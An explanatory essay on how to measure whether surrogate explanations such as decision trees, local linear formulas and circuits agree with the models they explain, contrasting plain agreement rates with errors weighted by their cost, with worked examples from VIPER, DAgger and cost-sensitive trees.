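# Which disagreements between a model and its explanation matter

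## What does it mean for an explanation to disagree with its model?

Many machine learning models, especially neural networks, compute their outputs in so many steps that nobody can follow them by reading the model. One common response is to build a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs and study that instead. When the simpler model is offered as an explanation of the more complex one, it is called a *surrogate*. It may be a decision tree, a short formula or a small part of a network.

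A surrogate almost never matches its model everywhere because, as Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an explanation that did would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Some disagreement is therefore inherent in the method, and anyone who grades a surrogate has to decide how to count it. Graders usually count every mismatch equally, but they could instead weight each one by how much harm it would cause.

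### Three surrogates

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that play simple games. In one game, a toy version of the video game Pong, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a bouncing ball from dropping out. A *state* of the game is described by five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, which here means left, right or stay. The network and the tree are both policies. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the five numbers, and the network it imitates is its *oracle*. The tree is useful because standard tools can check it for properties such as never losing, which is usually impractical for the network.

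When a bank's model turns down a loan application, United States law requires the bank to give the applicant the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that these must accurately describe the factors the bank actually scored. If the model is too complicated to read, an analyst can make many altered copies of the application, run each one through the model, and fit a linear formula to the results, usually giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure as the common core of a family of methods that includes LIME. The resulting formula, a weighted sum of income, debt and so on, describes the model only for applications close to this one.

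The last example comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a language model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". To find out how it did this, they replaced some of the network's parts with more readable ones and traced which of them contributed to the answer. They found three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, and each ran through parts that promote the word's first letter in the right position. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. It counts as a surrogate because the claim implies a prediction, that the circuit should still give roughly the network's answer after *ablation*, which replaces everything outside the circuit with uninformative values.

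### Fidelity and the agreement rate

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it explains. The simplest way to measure it is the *agreement rate*, the share of tested inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same output, counting each input equally. Craven and Shavlik used this measure in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) to grade decision trees extracted from neural networks on four classification tasks, including heart disease diagnosis and the voting records of members of Congress. The trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases.

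They reported accuracy separately from fidelity. Accuracy measures how well a model's outputs match the truth, while fidelity measures how well they match another model's outputs. On the heart disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. When a tree copies a network's mistakes, its fidelity rises and its accuracy falls. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates with high fidelity to a network sometimes predicted the data worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. This is not a defect if the goal is to explain the network, but it means that a high fidelity score can't be treated as evidence about the world.

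### The general form

An agreement rate looks like a bare count, with no judgement in it. It is in fact one setting of a more general score. Write f for the model and g for the surrogate:

**disagreement = the average, over x drawn from μ, of w(x) · d(f(x), g(x))**

For each input x, the distance d measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the weight w sets how much that input matters. The evaluator averages the weighted distance over inputs drawn from μ. A lower average is better, and zero means there is no disagreement that matters. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses the same form, without the separate weight, to unify eight explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP.

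The *test distribution* μ is the collection of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the evaluator measures fidelity. It is hard to define in games because a player's actions affect which states come next. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) lists several candidates: the states the network meets in play, the states the surrogate meets when it plays, or a chosen set of states with special influence on the outcome. Each gives a different fidelity score for the same pair of policies. The choice of inputs also matters for language models. The largest stand-in network that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. But they had kept only prompts on which the original was correct and less than 80% confident, to filter out "boring" tokens. The figure would presumably have been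 higher with those tokens included.

For a formula fitted around one decision, μ is the cloud of altered copies, and its width can change the explanation itself. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted formulas around the same point in a toy problem, using circles of different sizes. One feature's coefficient was positive with the widest circle and negative with the narrower ones. No choice of μ avoids this problem. Han and colleagues prove that when surrogates of the chosen form are too simple to reproduce the model, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in another.

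The distance d turns a pair of outputs into a number. For a yes-or-no decision, the obvious distance is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they differ. Suppose the bank denies a loan whenever the predicted chance of default exceeds 50%. The distance is then 1 if the model predicts 51% and the surrogate 49%, but 0 if the model predicts 51% and the surrogate 99%. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses this yes-or-no match for classification, but for numerical predictions it uses a relative error, the difference divided by the larger of the two values. By that measure the first pair is about 4% apart and the second about 48%, so the second pair is now further apart than the first. Other distances include squared error, correlation and KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution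 is from another, zero when they are identical). These are listed in the catalogue of evaluation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which also allows for arbitrary loss functions.

Setting the remaining term, the weight w, to 1 everywhere and using the yes-or-no distance turns the formula into the share of inputs on which the two models differ, which is 1 minus the agreement rate. Reporting the agreement rate therefore treats every mismatch as equally important, whether or not the evaluator meant to. Even modest changes to this measure reweight the mismatches. For example, the same catalogue records a practice of computing fidelity separately for each class when one class is much rarer than the other. If a test set holds 950 approvals and 50 denials, averaging the two class scores equally gives each denial 19 times the weight of each approval.

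Games supply a weight with a clearer meaning. After each step the environment returns a *reward*, a number the policy is supposed to accumulate. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward expected from taking that action there and then following a given policy. When the ball is far from the paddle, moving left and staying put may have nearly the same Q-value, since there is plenty of time to correct. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, only one action may keep the game going. The *value gap* is the Q-value of the oracle's action minus the Q-value of the surrogate's action in the same state, and it measures the expected reward lost through that disagreement. *Consequence-weighted fidelity* is fidelity in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the loss it causes, and for policies the value gap is the natural candidate for measuring that loss.

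The value gap depends on which wrong action the surrogate takes, whereas w(x) in the formula depends only on the state. To train their trees, Bastani and colleagues therefore use the worst case, weighting each state by the difference between the Q-value of the oracle's action and that of the worst available action. They leave the tree-learning algorithm unchanged and sample states with higher weights more often for the training set. In expectation, this is equivalent to weighting the errors directly, because an input that counts double contributes as much to an average as an input that appears twice as often. The division between μ and w is thus partly a matter of convention, but it is still useful because how often a situation occurs and how bad an error in it would be are separate facts, which people usually learn from separate sources.

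Disagreement can also be measured without averaging. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard (2024)* considers explainers that produce a separate surrogate around each input, and proposes that the user set a tolerable error rate and count the share of inputs whose surrogate exceeds it. Shanklin and colleagues, who similarly split such scores into comparisons, assessment and aggregation, show that each of three established criteria can reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. They conclude that asking for a faithful explanation leaves open what exactly is being claimed about the model. Each criterion specifies this differently, they argue, and the choice among them has to be justified by the explanation's intended use.

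### A worked example

Suppose we test two surrogates of the same game-playing network on the same 1,000 states. Surrogate A disagrees with the network in 50 states, and each disagreement reduces the reward by 0.1 units. Surrogate B disagrees in only 5, but each disagreement reduces the reward by 20 units.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in 1,000 states | 50 | 5 |
| Cost of each | 0.1 | 20 |
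| Agreement rate | 95% | 99.5% |
| Total cost | 5 | 100 |
| Average cost per state | 0.005 | 0.1 |

B has a tenth of A's mismatches, so it is clearly the better surrogate by agreement rate, but it is twenty times worse by cost. The surrogates are the same in both rows, and only w changes. In Pong, A might be a tree that moves the paddle back and forth needlessly while the ball is far away, and B a tree that copies the network perfectly except in a handful of states where the ball is about to get past the paddle.

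B errs a tenth as often as A, so its total value gap is larger whenever its average error has more than ten times the value gap of A's. Here the ratio is 200, so the reversal would hold with much less extreme numbers. A proof by Bastani and colleagues justifies adding up value gaps. If the states are those the surrogate itself visits in play, the expected sum of its value gaps over a game equals the reward it loses compared with the oracle.

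### Matching outputs and matching reasoning

An explanation is usually supposed to convey the reasons for a model's outputs, and it can get those reasons wrong even when it reproduces the outputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate with a rule about race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A defendant given that rule as the explanation would wrongly conclude that the prediction was based on race.

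A better test distribution would catch this error, because changing the recorded race while holding age and criminal history fixed changes the surrogate's output but not the model's. Some differences in reasoning, like this one, change the output on inputs that nobody tested, but others don't change it on any input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which work differently but all return the same sorted list for every input. No choice of μ, d or w applied to the outputs could tell them apart. Olah also built a small case in which the mismatch arises by itself. The original network computed absolute values, and the training data for its stand-in contained one point repeated many times. The stand-in developed a component devoted to that point, though the original treats it like any other.

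It is harder to say how much the two kinds of matching differ in practice. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using eleven language models and yes-or-no reading questions. Their surrogates are full language models standing in for other language models, not simplified ones. For the typical pair, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The figure was 45% for the effect of deleting a sentence from the prompt, which shows what an answer depended on. The gap shrank once they separated the questions by correct answer, and it reversed on questions both models got right, so part of the agreement on outputs arose because both models often answered correctly.

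Weighting disagreements by their consequences does not close this gap, because the weights still apply to outputs. Researchers disagree about whether it improves even the comparison of outputs. Bastani and colleagues give more weight to states where a mistake loses more reward, and obtain small trees that play as well as the network. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such training favours trees that earn reward over trees that act like the network, and so stops explaining the network. For Bewley, the answer depends on whether the goal is to replace the network or to understand it.

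## Can a surrogate agree almost everywhere and still fail?

It can, and Bastani and colleagues prove it with an environment small enough to check by hand. Picture a corridor of 19 positions, numbered from −9 at the left end to 9 at the right. The player starts at 0, has at most 30 steps, and can move left, right or down. Down works only at position −8, where it leads to a prize of 30. Position 9 pays 29.5. Collecting either reward ends the episode. So does walking out past the left end or trying a move that the position does not allow, and those pay nothing. (The original corridor can have any length, and this is one case of it.)

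The oracle walks left to −8, goes down and earns 30. If someone places it anywhere in the right half short of position 9, it walks back, because 30 steps leave enough time.

Two very crude surrogates each move in only one direction. "Always left" agrees with the oracle at every position it visits except −8, where it moves past the prize and out of the corridor. "Always right" disagrees with the oracle at positions 0 to 8 and agrees only at 9, where right is the only move allowed.

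| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the episode ends | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreements | 1 | 9 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of the disagreements | 30 | eight cost 0, one costs 0.5 |
| Reward earned, out of 30 | 0 | 29.5 |

Eight of the nine wrong moves lose nothing, because an oracle that took over after any of them could still reach the prize. The ninth, from position 8 to position 9, yields 29.5 instead of 30.

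A longer corridor makes the contrast starker. With 99 positions on each side, always left agrees with the oracle on 99 steps out of 100 and still earns nothing. In general, its share of disagreements shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps allowed, but it always loses the whole prize. For always right, the share of disagreements stays roughly constant and the loss per step shrinks. The paper's appendix puts that share at 1 − 1/T, which is too high, since nine disagreements are 90% of the steps before the episode ends but only 30% of all 30 steps. Correcting this doesn't affect the theorem, which only concerns how the quantities grow with T.

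### Why the value gaps add up to the lost reward

The last row of the table follows from the row above it, and this holds in any environment. Write Q(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s when the oracle plays from then on, and V(s) for the Q-value of the oracle's own action, which is what the oracle expects to earn from s onward. Both also depend on how many steps remain, which the notation here leaves out. If π is the surrogate, the value gap in state s is

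**V(s) − Q(s, π(s))**

It is zero wherever the two policies agree.

Let the surrogate play a whole game, passing through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collecting rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. In state sₜ its action brings the reward rₜ and leads to sₜ₊₁, from which the oracle would expect to earn V(sₜ₊₁). So Q(sₜ, π(sₜ)) is, on average, rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), and the value gap at that step is

**V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ**

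When we add up the gaps over the game, every V between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The last V is zero because the game is over and no reward remains. That leaves

**sum of the gaps = V(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + … )**

V(s₀) is the oracle's expected reward from the start, and the bracket is the reward the surrogate earned. Averaged over the game's randomness, the value gaps therefore sum to exactly the reward the surrogate loses (Lemma 2.1 in the paper). In the corridor, V drops from 30 at position −8 to 0 at position −9, so the always-left policy incurs its entire loss of 30 in that one step.

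Another way to see this is to imagine that the surrogate plays the first few steps and then hands over to the oracle. Delaying the handover by one step changes a single action, so it changes the expected reward by the value gap at that step. Moving the handover one step at a time from the start of the game to the end turns the oracle's game into the surrogate's, so the total change in expected reward is the sum of these gaps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses this argument in a closely related proof.

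The general result is older than policy extraction. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) credits it to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which uses the same difference with the opposite sign and calls it the advantage of an action. The result holds even if the oracle is bad. If the surrogate chooses a better action than the oracle, the gap is negative and reduces the total.

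An agreement rate, by contrast, gives only an upper bound on the loss. If the worst disagreement causes a loss of u, then n disagreements cause a loss of at most n times u. In the corridor, u is 30 and there are nine disagreements, so the bound on the loss from "always right" is 270, while the actual loss is 0.5.

### Why the states must be the surrogate's own

The terms cancel only if each state on the list is the one the surrogate's previous action led to. If an evaluator collects the value gaps along the oracle's path instead, the terms don't cancel, and the sum no longer equals the lost reward.

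In practice, a surrogate that agrees almost everywhere can still fail because one mistake can take it to states the oracle never visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the resulting loss for imitation learning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Imitation learning means training a policy to copy an expert's actions, usually by fitting it to states that the expert visited. Suppose the copy errs on a fraction ε of those states, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The extra loss over T steps can then reach T²ε, compared with only Tε for T separate decisions with the same error rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains that T is squared because an early mistake may add loss at every remaining step, and there are T chances to make one.

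A high agreement rate can then be misleading. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its oracle on 99.9% of the states the oracle visits, in a game that lasts 1,000 steps and gives 1 unit of reward per step. Suppose its errors are independent, and after a single error it can't recover and gets no reward for the rest of the game. It has a 63% chance of making an error at some point, and on average it misses about 368 of the 1,000 units. If it also disagrees with the oracle at every step after its first error, its agreement rate on the states it visits itself is only about 63%.

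Ross and colleagues saw the same thing in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, they trained a simple steering controller on a human driver's laps. Training on more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained on its games often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner had never been in.

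Their remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the oracle, record the states it visits and its action in each, and train a first surrogate on them.
2. Run the surrogate, record the states it visits, and ask the oracle what it would have done there.
3. Add these to all the earlier data, train a new surrogate, and return to step 2.

The final output is the surrogate that did best in validation. On the kart track, the controller stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. Querying a human oracle takes a lot of effort, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes several methods that need fewer queries. A neural network is easy to query, so the procedure is well suited to extracting surrogates.

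How far compounding can be avoided depends on whether the copy can match the original. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that for deterministic policies the squared term is avoidable, even when training uses only the expert's own states, if the copy is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. But the paper mostly assumes that the set of policies under consideration includes the expert, which is usually not true for a surrogate designed to be simpler than its model. For copies that cannot match the expert, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that error amplification returns. Any training objective of the usual kind, which adds up a separate loss for each step, can produce a copy that does worse than the best available one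 by a factor that grows with the length of the task. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones do the most damage, and therefore which should be weighted most heavily.

Measuring agreement on the surrogate's own states does not make the agreement rate reliable, however. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. A policy that drives straight off the cliff may still score very well, because the expert would also keep the wheel straight after going over, so one disagreement is followed by a long run of agreement. Similarly, if we count all 30 steps and treat the 20 after Always left's exit as agreement, its agreement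 rate rises from 90% to almost 97%.

### What the weights do to the guarantee

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger's surrogate loses at most about

**u · T · ε**

where T is again the length of the game and u is the largest value gap that any single action can cause. Here ε is the share of disagreements that the best surrogate of the chosen kind would have on all the states collected. When the oracle can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to T. When one mistake can forfeit the rest of the game, u is itself about as large as T and the square is back. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during training.

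Bastani and colleagues keep DAgger's procedure and change the loss. They call the result Q-DAgger, and its bound is

**T · ε′**

where ε′ is the average on the same kind of data when each disagreement counts by the worst-case weight they also use to train their trees. This weight replaces the exact value gap because the proof needs a convex loss, one without separate valleys in which training could get stuck.

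The weights in ε′ replace the factor u. DAgger's bound uses u to weight every disagreement by the largest loss a single mistake can cause anywhere in the game, whereas ε′ weights each disagreement by the loss from the worst action in that state. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and gives 1 unit of reward per step, and a single mistake can lose up to 1,000 units. Suppose also that the best available surrogate disagrees with the oracle on 1% of steps, all in states where the worst action loses only 2 units. DAgger's bound is then 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 units, which is uninformative because it is ten times the game's total reward. Q-DAgger's bound is 1,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20 units.

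The bound's conditions often don't hold in practice. The number of training rounds required grows with the square of T times the square of the largest weight, so it can grow with the fourth power of the game's length. The bound also requires a learning method whose average loss, over many rounds, approaches that of the best fixed surrogate. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no such method is available for decision trees. VIPER, the version they use to train trees, is therefore a heuristic without this guarantee.

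The corridor also shows that the weights can rank surrogates wrongly. The worst move at positions 0 to 8 is down, which ends the episode with nothing, so each of those positions has a weight of 30, as does every position on the left as far as −8. Always left therefore scores 1 × 30 = 30, and always right scores 9 × 30 = 270. A learner that picks the rule with the lower score would choose always left, which earns nothing. The bound still holds, since it comes to 30 here, exactly what always left loses. But only the exact value gap ranks the two surrogates correctly, because it uses the action the surrogate takes and ignores worse ones that it never would.

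### Critical states

Weighting matters because mistakes in a few places often do most of the harm. Bastani and colleagues describe *critical states*, in which failing to take the oracle's action forfeits all later reward. Their example is cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. Once the pole has fallen, the cart can earn no more reward.

Other definitions are less absolute. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when the Q-value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. For example, a car on an empty highway can speed up or drift slightly without consequence, but when a vehicle just ahead brakes hard, almost every action except braking is bad. For policies without Q-values, they call a state critical if the policy strongly prefers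 a few actions there. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a third measure, the best Q-value minus the worst, which a teaching program can use to decide when to give its limited advice. For an oracle that always picks its highest-valued action, this equals the weight in Q-DAgger. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) calls this measure pessimistic because it assumes that the student will take the worst action.

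These measures can disagree. Suppose a state has ten actions, nine worth 30 and one worth 0. The best action exceeds the worst by 30 but the average by only 3. If instead one action is worth 30 and nine are worth 0, those gaps are 30 and 27. A policy that departs from the oracle in the second state loses 30 whichever other action it picks, but in the first it loses nothing unless it picks the one bad action. How critical a state is therefore depends on which action we expect the policy to take instead of the right one.

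*Drowning in Routine* (2026), which studies training agents that act over many turns, deals with this by ignoring actions the policy would never take. It calls a state routine if all the actions the policy might take there lead to the same distribution of final rewards, and critical otherwise.

Two measurements suggest that losses from bad choices can be concentrated in a small share of decisions, though the degree will vary by task. *CARL* (2025) examined a language model that answers questions by searching for information over several turns, repeatedly resampling its action in each of 294 states from 70 tasks. The choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome in over half the states and a large effect in around 10%. If the same proportions held in the states where a surrogate was compared with its model, the surrogate could choose badly in all the most important states and still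 have an agreement rate near 90%. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates how many random actions in a row an agent can take before it loses more than a tolerable amount of reward. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the least room for error contained 47% of its losses.

### What the argument assumes

The lemma is exact only if the Q-values are. A trained network usually supplies estimates, and small errors in them can exceed small gaps. If each value in the corridor were off by up to 0.1, each gap could be off by 0.2, and the total over the nine disagreements of the "always right" policy could be off by 1.8, more than three times its true loss. Some oracles have no Q-values, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the oracle gives each action. This logarithm measures how strongly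 the oracle prefers an action, which tracks the reward at stake only if the oracle's training made the two correspond.

Even with perfect values, a gap measures how much a mistake would worsen the outcome if the oracle took over immediately afterwards. Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper gives the example of two roads to the same destination, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. An expert driver takes the ridge. For a surrogate that can't steer precisely enough, turning onto the ridge is the fatal decision, but that decision matches the expert's and so has no gap. The whole loss is assigned to a later steering error. The gaps still add up to the correct total, but anyone who used them to find out which decision mattered would pick the steering error instead of the turn. A learner trained to minimise these gaps will keep choosing the ridge for the same reason.

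The argument also requires a known reward to compute the Q-values it subtracts, and a model that classifies loan applications, unlike a game, doesn't come with a penalty for each error. It also assumes that a surrogate should preserve total reward. The "always right" surrogate keeps 98% of the reward while giving the wrong move at nine of the ten positions it visits, and anyone who shares Liu, Chen and Tan's objection would deny that it explains the oracle at all.

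## What changes in practice when errors are weighted by their cost?

In the experiments so far, weighting errors by their cost has mostly produced smaller trees that play equally well, and in some games trees that play better. The main evidence comes from VIPER, the method Bastani and colleagues use to train their trees, and from a later variant that extends the weighting.

### How VIPER builds a tree

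Bastani and colleagues add a resampling step, the third below, to DAgger. One round of VIPER goes as follows:

1. Play several games with the latest tree and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the oracle plays.
2. Label each state with the oracle's action, and add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, picking each state with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the value of the oracle's action minus the value of the worst action available.
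4. Fit a decision tree to the new training set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

The resampling matters because CART builds a tree one question at a time, choosing the question that best separates the examples by label. The states that appear most often therefore have the most influence on each choice.

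Suppose the collection holds 10,000 states. In 9,900 of them the worst action loses 0.1 units of reward, and in the other 100 it loses 20. Those 100 states are 1% of the collection but about 67% of the resampled training set. A small tree can make only a few splits, and CART will now use most of them to get the 100 high-loss states right.

States where every action is equally good have zero weight, so they never enter the training set. The tree still gives an action for these states, but that action depends on how CART happened to divide the other states. Someone reading the tree to find out what the network does in such a state could easily be misled.

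### Smaller trees for the same score

In Atari Pong, the player gains a point for each round won and loses one for each round lost, up to a best possible score of 21. The oracle was a neural network that always scored 21. Bastani and colleagues trained trees of various depths with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted DAgger | Ratio |
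|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 | 4 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 | 27 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 | 10 |

Each node is either a question or a final action, called a leaf. The 769-node tree has 385 leaves, each reached by its own chain of questions, and the 7,967-node tree has 3,984. Few people would want to read either one. The 127-node tree, which loses one point, has 64 leaves, and a patient reader could read it all.

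Bastani and colleagues care about tree size mainly because small trees are quicker to check. One of their checks measures how far a state can change before the tree picks a different action. It took 36 to 40 seconds per state on the large DAgger tree and under 3 seconds on VIPER's smaller tree.

The VIPER paper says its trees are smaller "likely" because the method prioritises critical states. The caution is appropriate, since the paper doesn't compare the two kinds of tree directly on those states. It also doesn't report how often either kind agrees with the network, so we can't tell whether the smaller trees are less faithful by the usual measure.

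Pong is also a favourable case for VIPER because its states differ so much in weight. If every state in a game had about the same weight, resampling would barely change the training set, and VIPER would produce roughly the same trees as DAgger.

### A cost for each wrong action

VIPER weights each state by the loss from the worst action there, whichever mistake the tree makes, which is why its weights ranked the two corridor surrogates wrongly. This can't happen with only two actions, because the only wrong action is also the worst one, but with three or more the weight can be far from the actual loss.

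In *Cost-Sensitive Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nishtala and Ravindran instead put a separate cost on each action. The cost of action a in state s is

**max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)**

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in that state. If the oracle always takes its highest-valued action, this is exactly the value gap.

They use these costs while building the tree. CART normally chooses questions that split the states into groups that mostly share a label, and each leaf outputs the most common label among its states. Their version chooses questions that leave the lowest total cost, and each leaf outputs the action with the lowest total cost for its states.

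For example, ten highway states might end up in the same leaf, so the tree has to give one action for all of them. In six of them, the oracle changes lanes, which is worth 10, and braking would be worth 9. In the other four, the oracle brakes, which is worth 10, and changing lanes would be worth 2. Accelerating causes a crash in all ten and is worth 0.

| Action at the leaf | States where it matches the oracle | Error with VIPER's weights | Actual cost |
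|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 6 | 40 | 32 |
| Brake | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 100 | 100 |

VIPER gives each of these states a weight of 10, because accelerating is always possible and always disastrous. Equal weights have no effect, so the tree follows the majority label and changes lanes. The cost-sensitive rule chooses braking, which matches the oracle less often but loses less than a fifth as much.

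Nishtala and Ravindran applied the idea to VIPER and to MoET, which combines several trees, and tested both in four environments. The figures below come from Nishtala's own account.

The clearest gain was in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land softly. The oracle scored 207.2, while the best VIPER tree, which used up to 11 tests in a row, scored 169.9. A cost-sensitive tree that used at most 9 scored 203.2, closing about 89% of the gap. A cost-sensitive tree limited to 7 tests also scored higher than the best VIPER tree.

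In a highway driving simulation, the researchers also tried trees with a single question. VIPER's tree mostly accelerated, because that was the most common label in the data, and scored 8.6. The cost-sensitive tree mostly braked and scored 21.1. Braking is clearly better for a tree this crude, but the tree would mislead anyone who used it to learn what the network does most often.

Taxi is a grid world in which the agent picks up and drops off passengers. Nishtala compared the mistakes that a cost-sensitive tree and a VIPER tree, each up to 7 questions deep, made on the same set of Taxi states. More than 90% of the cost-sensitive tree's mistakes lost less than 1 unit of reward, typically because the route was slightly longer. Most of VIPER's mistakes lost between 1 and 3 units because the agent had to turn back. A small share lost about 10 units because of the penalty for trying to drop the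 passenger off at an illegal location.

The cost-sensitive trees consistently matched the oracle's action less often than the original trees did, but earned more reward. This is possible when the extra mistakes lose little enough reward. If a mistake typically loses 0.5 units of reward in one tree and 2 in another, the first tree can make almost four times as many mistakes and still lose less in total.

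The gains varied. Nishtala says the new trees match or beat the originals and are often shallower. The account gives no spread across training runs, so the size of the gains is less certain than their direction. It also doesn't show how the method would perform with a weaker oracle, whose Q-values would presumably be less reliable.

### How recent papers score fidelity

Several extraction papers from 2025 and 2026 still measure fidelity without weighting errors by their cost, if they measure it at all, and report reward separately.

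*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) presents SILVER, a method that uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, to find states on the boundary between two actions. It then fits a simple formula to those states. For cart-pole, the formula is a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and it determines whether to push left or right. Li and colleagues compare the reward this formula earns with the network's.

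The original method was built for two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to two Atari games with 9 and 18 actions. They define fidelity as the agreement rate, the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action, and they found it a poor guide to performance. A surrogate for the maze game MsPacman agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played badly. A decision tree for RoadRunner agreed only 54.7% of the time but played better than its network.

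This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two surrogates copied different networks in different games. They also had very little data to learn from, because the method takes only one boundary state for each pair of actions, or 36 states for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fixed the second problem by training on every state the network visited, and their LunarLander results allow a fairer comparison. They made two surrogates of the same network, a decision tree and a logistic regression. The logistic regression scores each action and picks the most likely one.

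| Surrogate | Agreement rate | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree agreed more often but earned less than a quarter as much. Qian and colleagues concluded that reward should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. But a surrogate that earns twice as much as its network is not reproducing what the network does. The network was one of their weaker ones, so a surrogate had plenty of room to do better by departing from it.

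In Qian and colleagues' MsPacman results, one network had learned to take the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Any surrogate that always outputs that action gets a perfect fidelity score, so the score is uninformative here, and they rightly disregard it.

They also tried linear regression, which predicts an action's number and rounds it to the nearest whole number. In RoadRunner it earned essentially no reward. The actions are numbered arbitrarily, so action 8 may be nothing like action 7, even though the two are nearly the same by numerical distance.

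When actions are quantities, such as how hard to push, numerical distance makes more sense. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract rules from networks of this kind in nine control tasks and measure fidelity by mean squared error. This gives large deviations extra weight, since an error of 0.2 counts four times as much as an error of 0.1. But the weight depends on how different the actions are, and a small difference can do serious harm. In one task the network has to keep a double pendulum upright, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that some surrogates did badly because tiny deviations were enough to upset it. More generally, they found that lower error did not always bring higher reward, which they attribute to small deviations adding up over time.

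ORCAID also reweights its training data in two ways, neither of which involves cost. It groups the visited states into clusters and samples the clusters equally, so that the states the network visits most often don't dominate. In later rounds it adds only states in which its own action differs a lot from the network's. The paper compares ORCAID with ordinary decision trees trained with DAgger, which it describes as a version of VIPER without Q-values. These trees did worse than ORCAID in most tasks, but the experiment can't show how much Q-values would have helped them.

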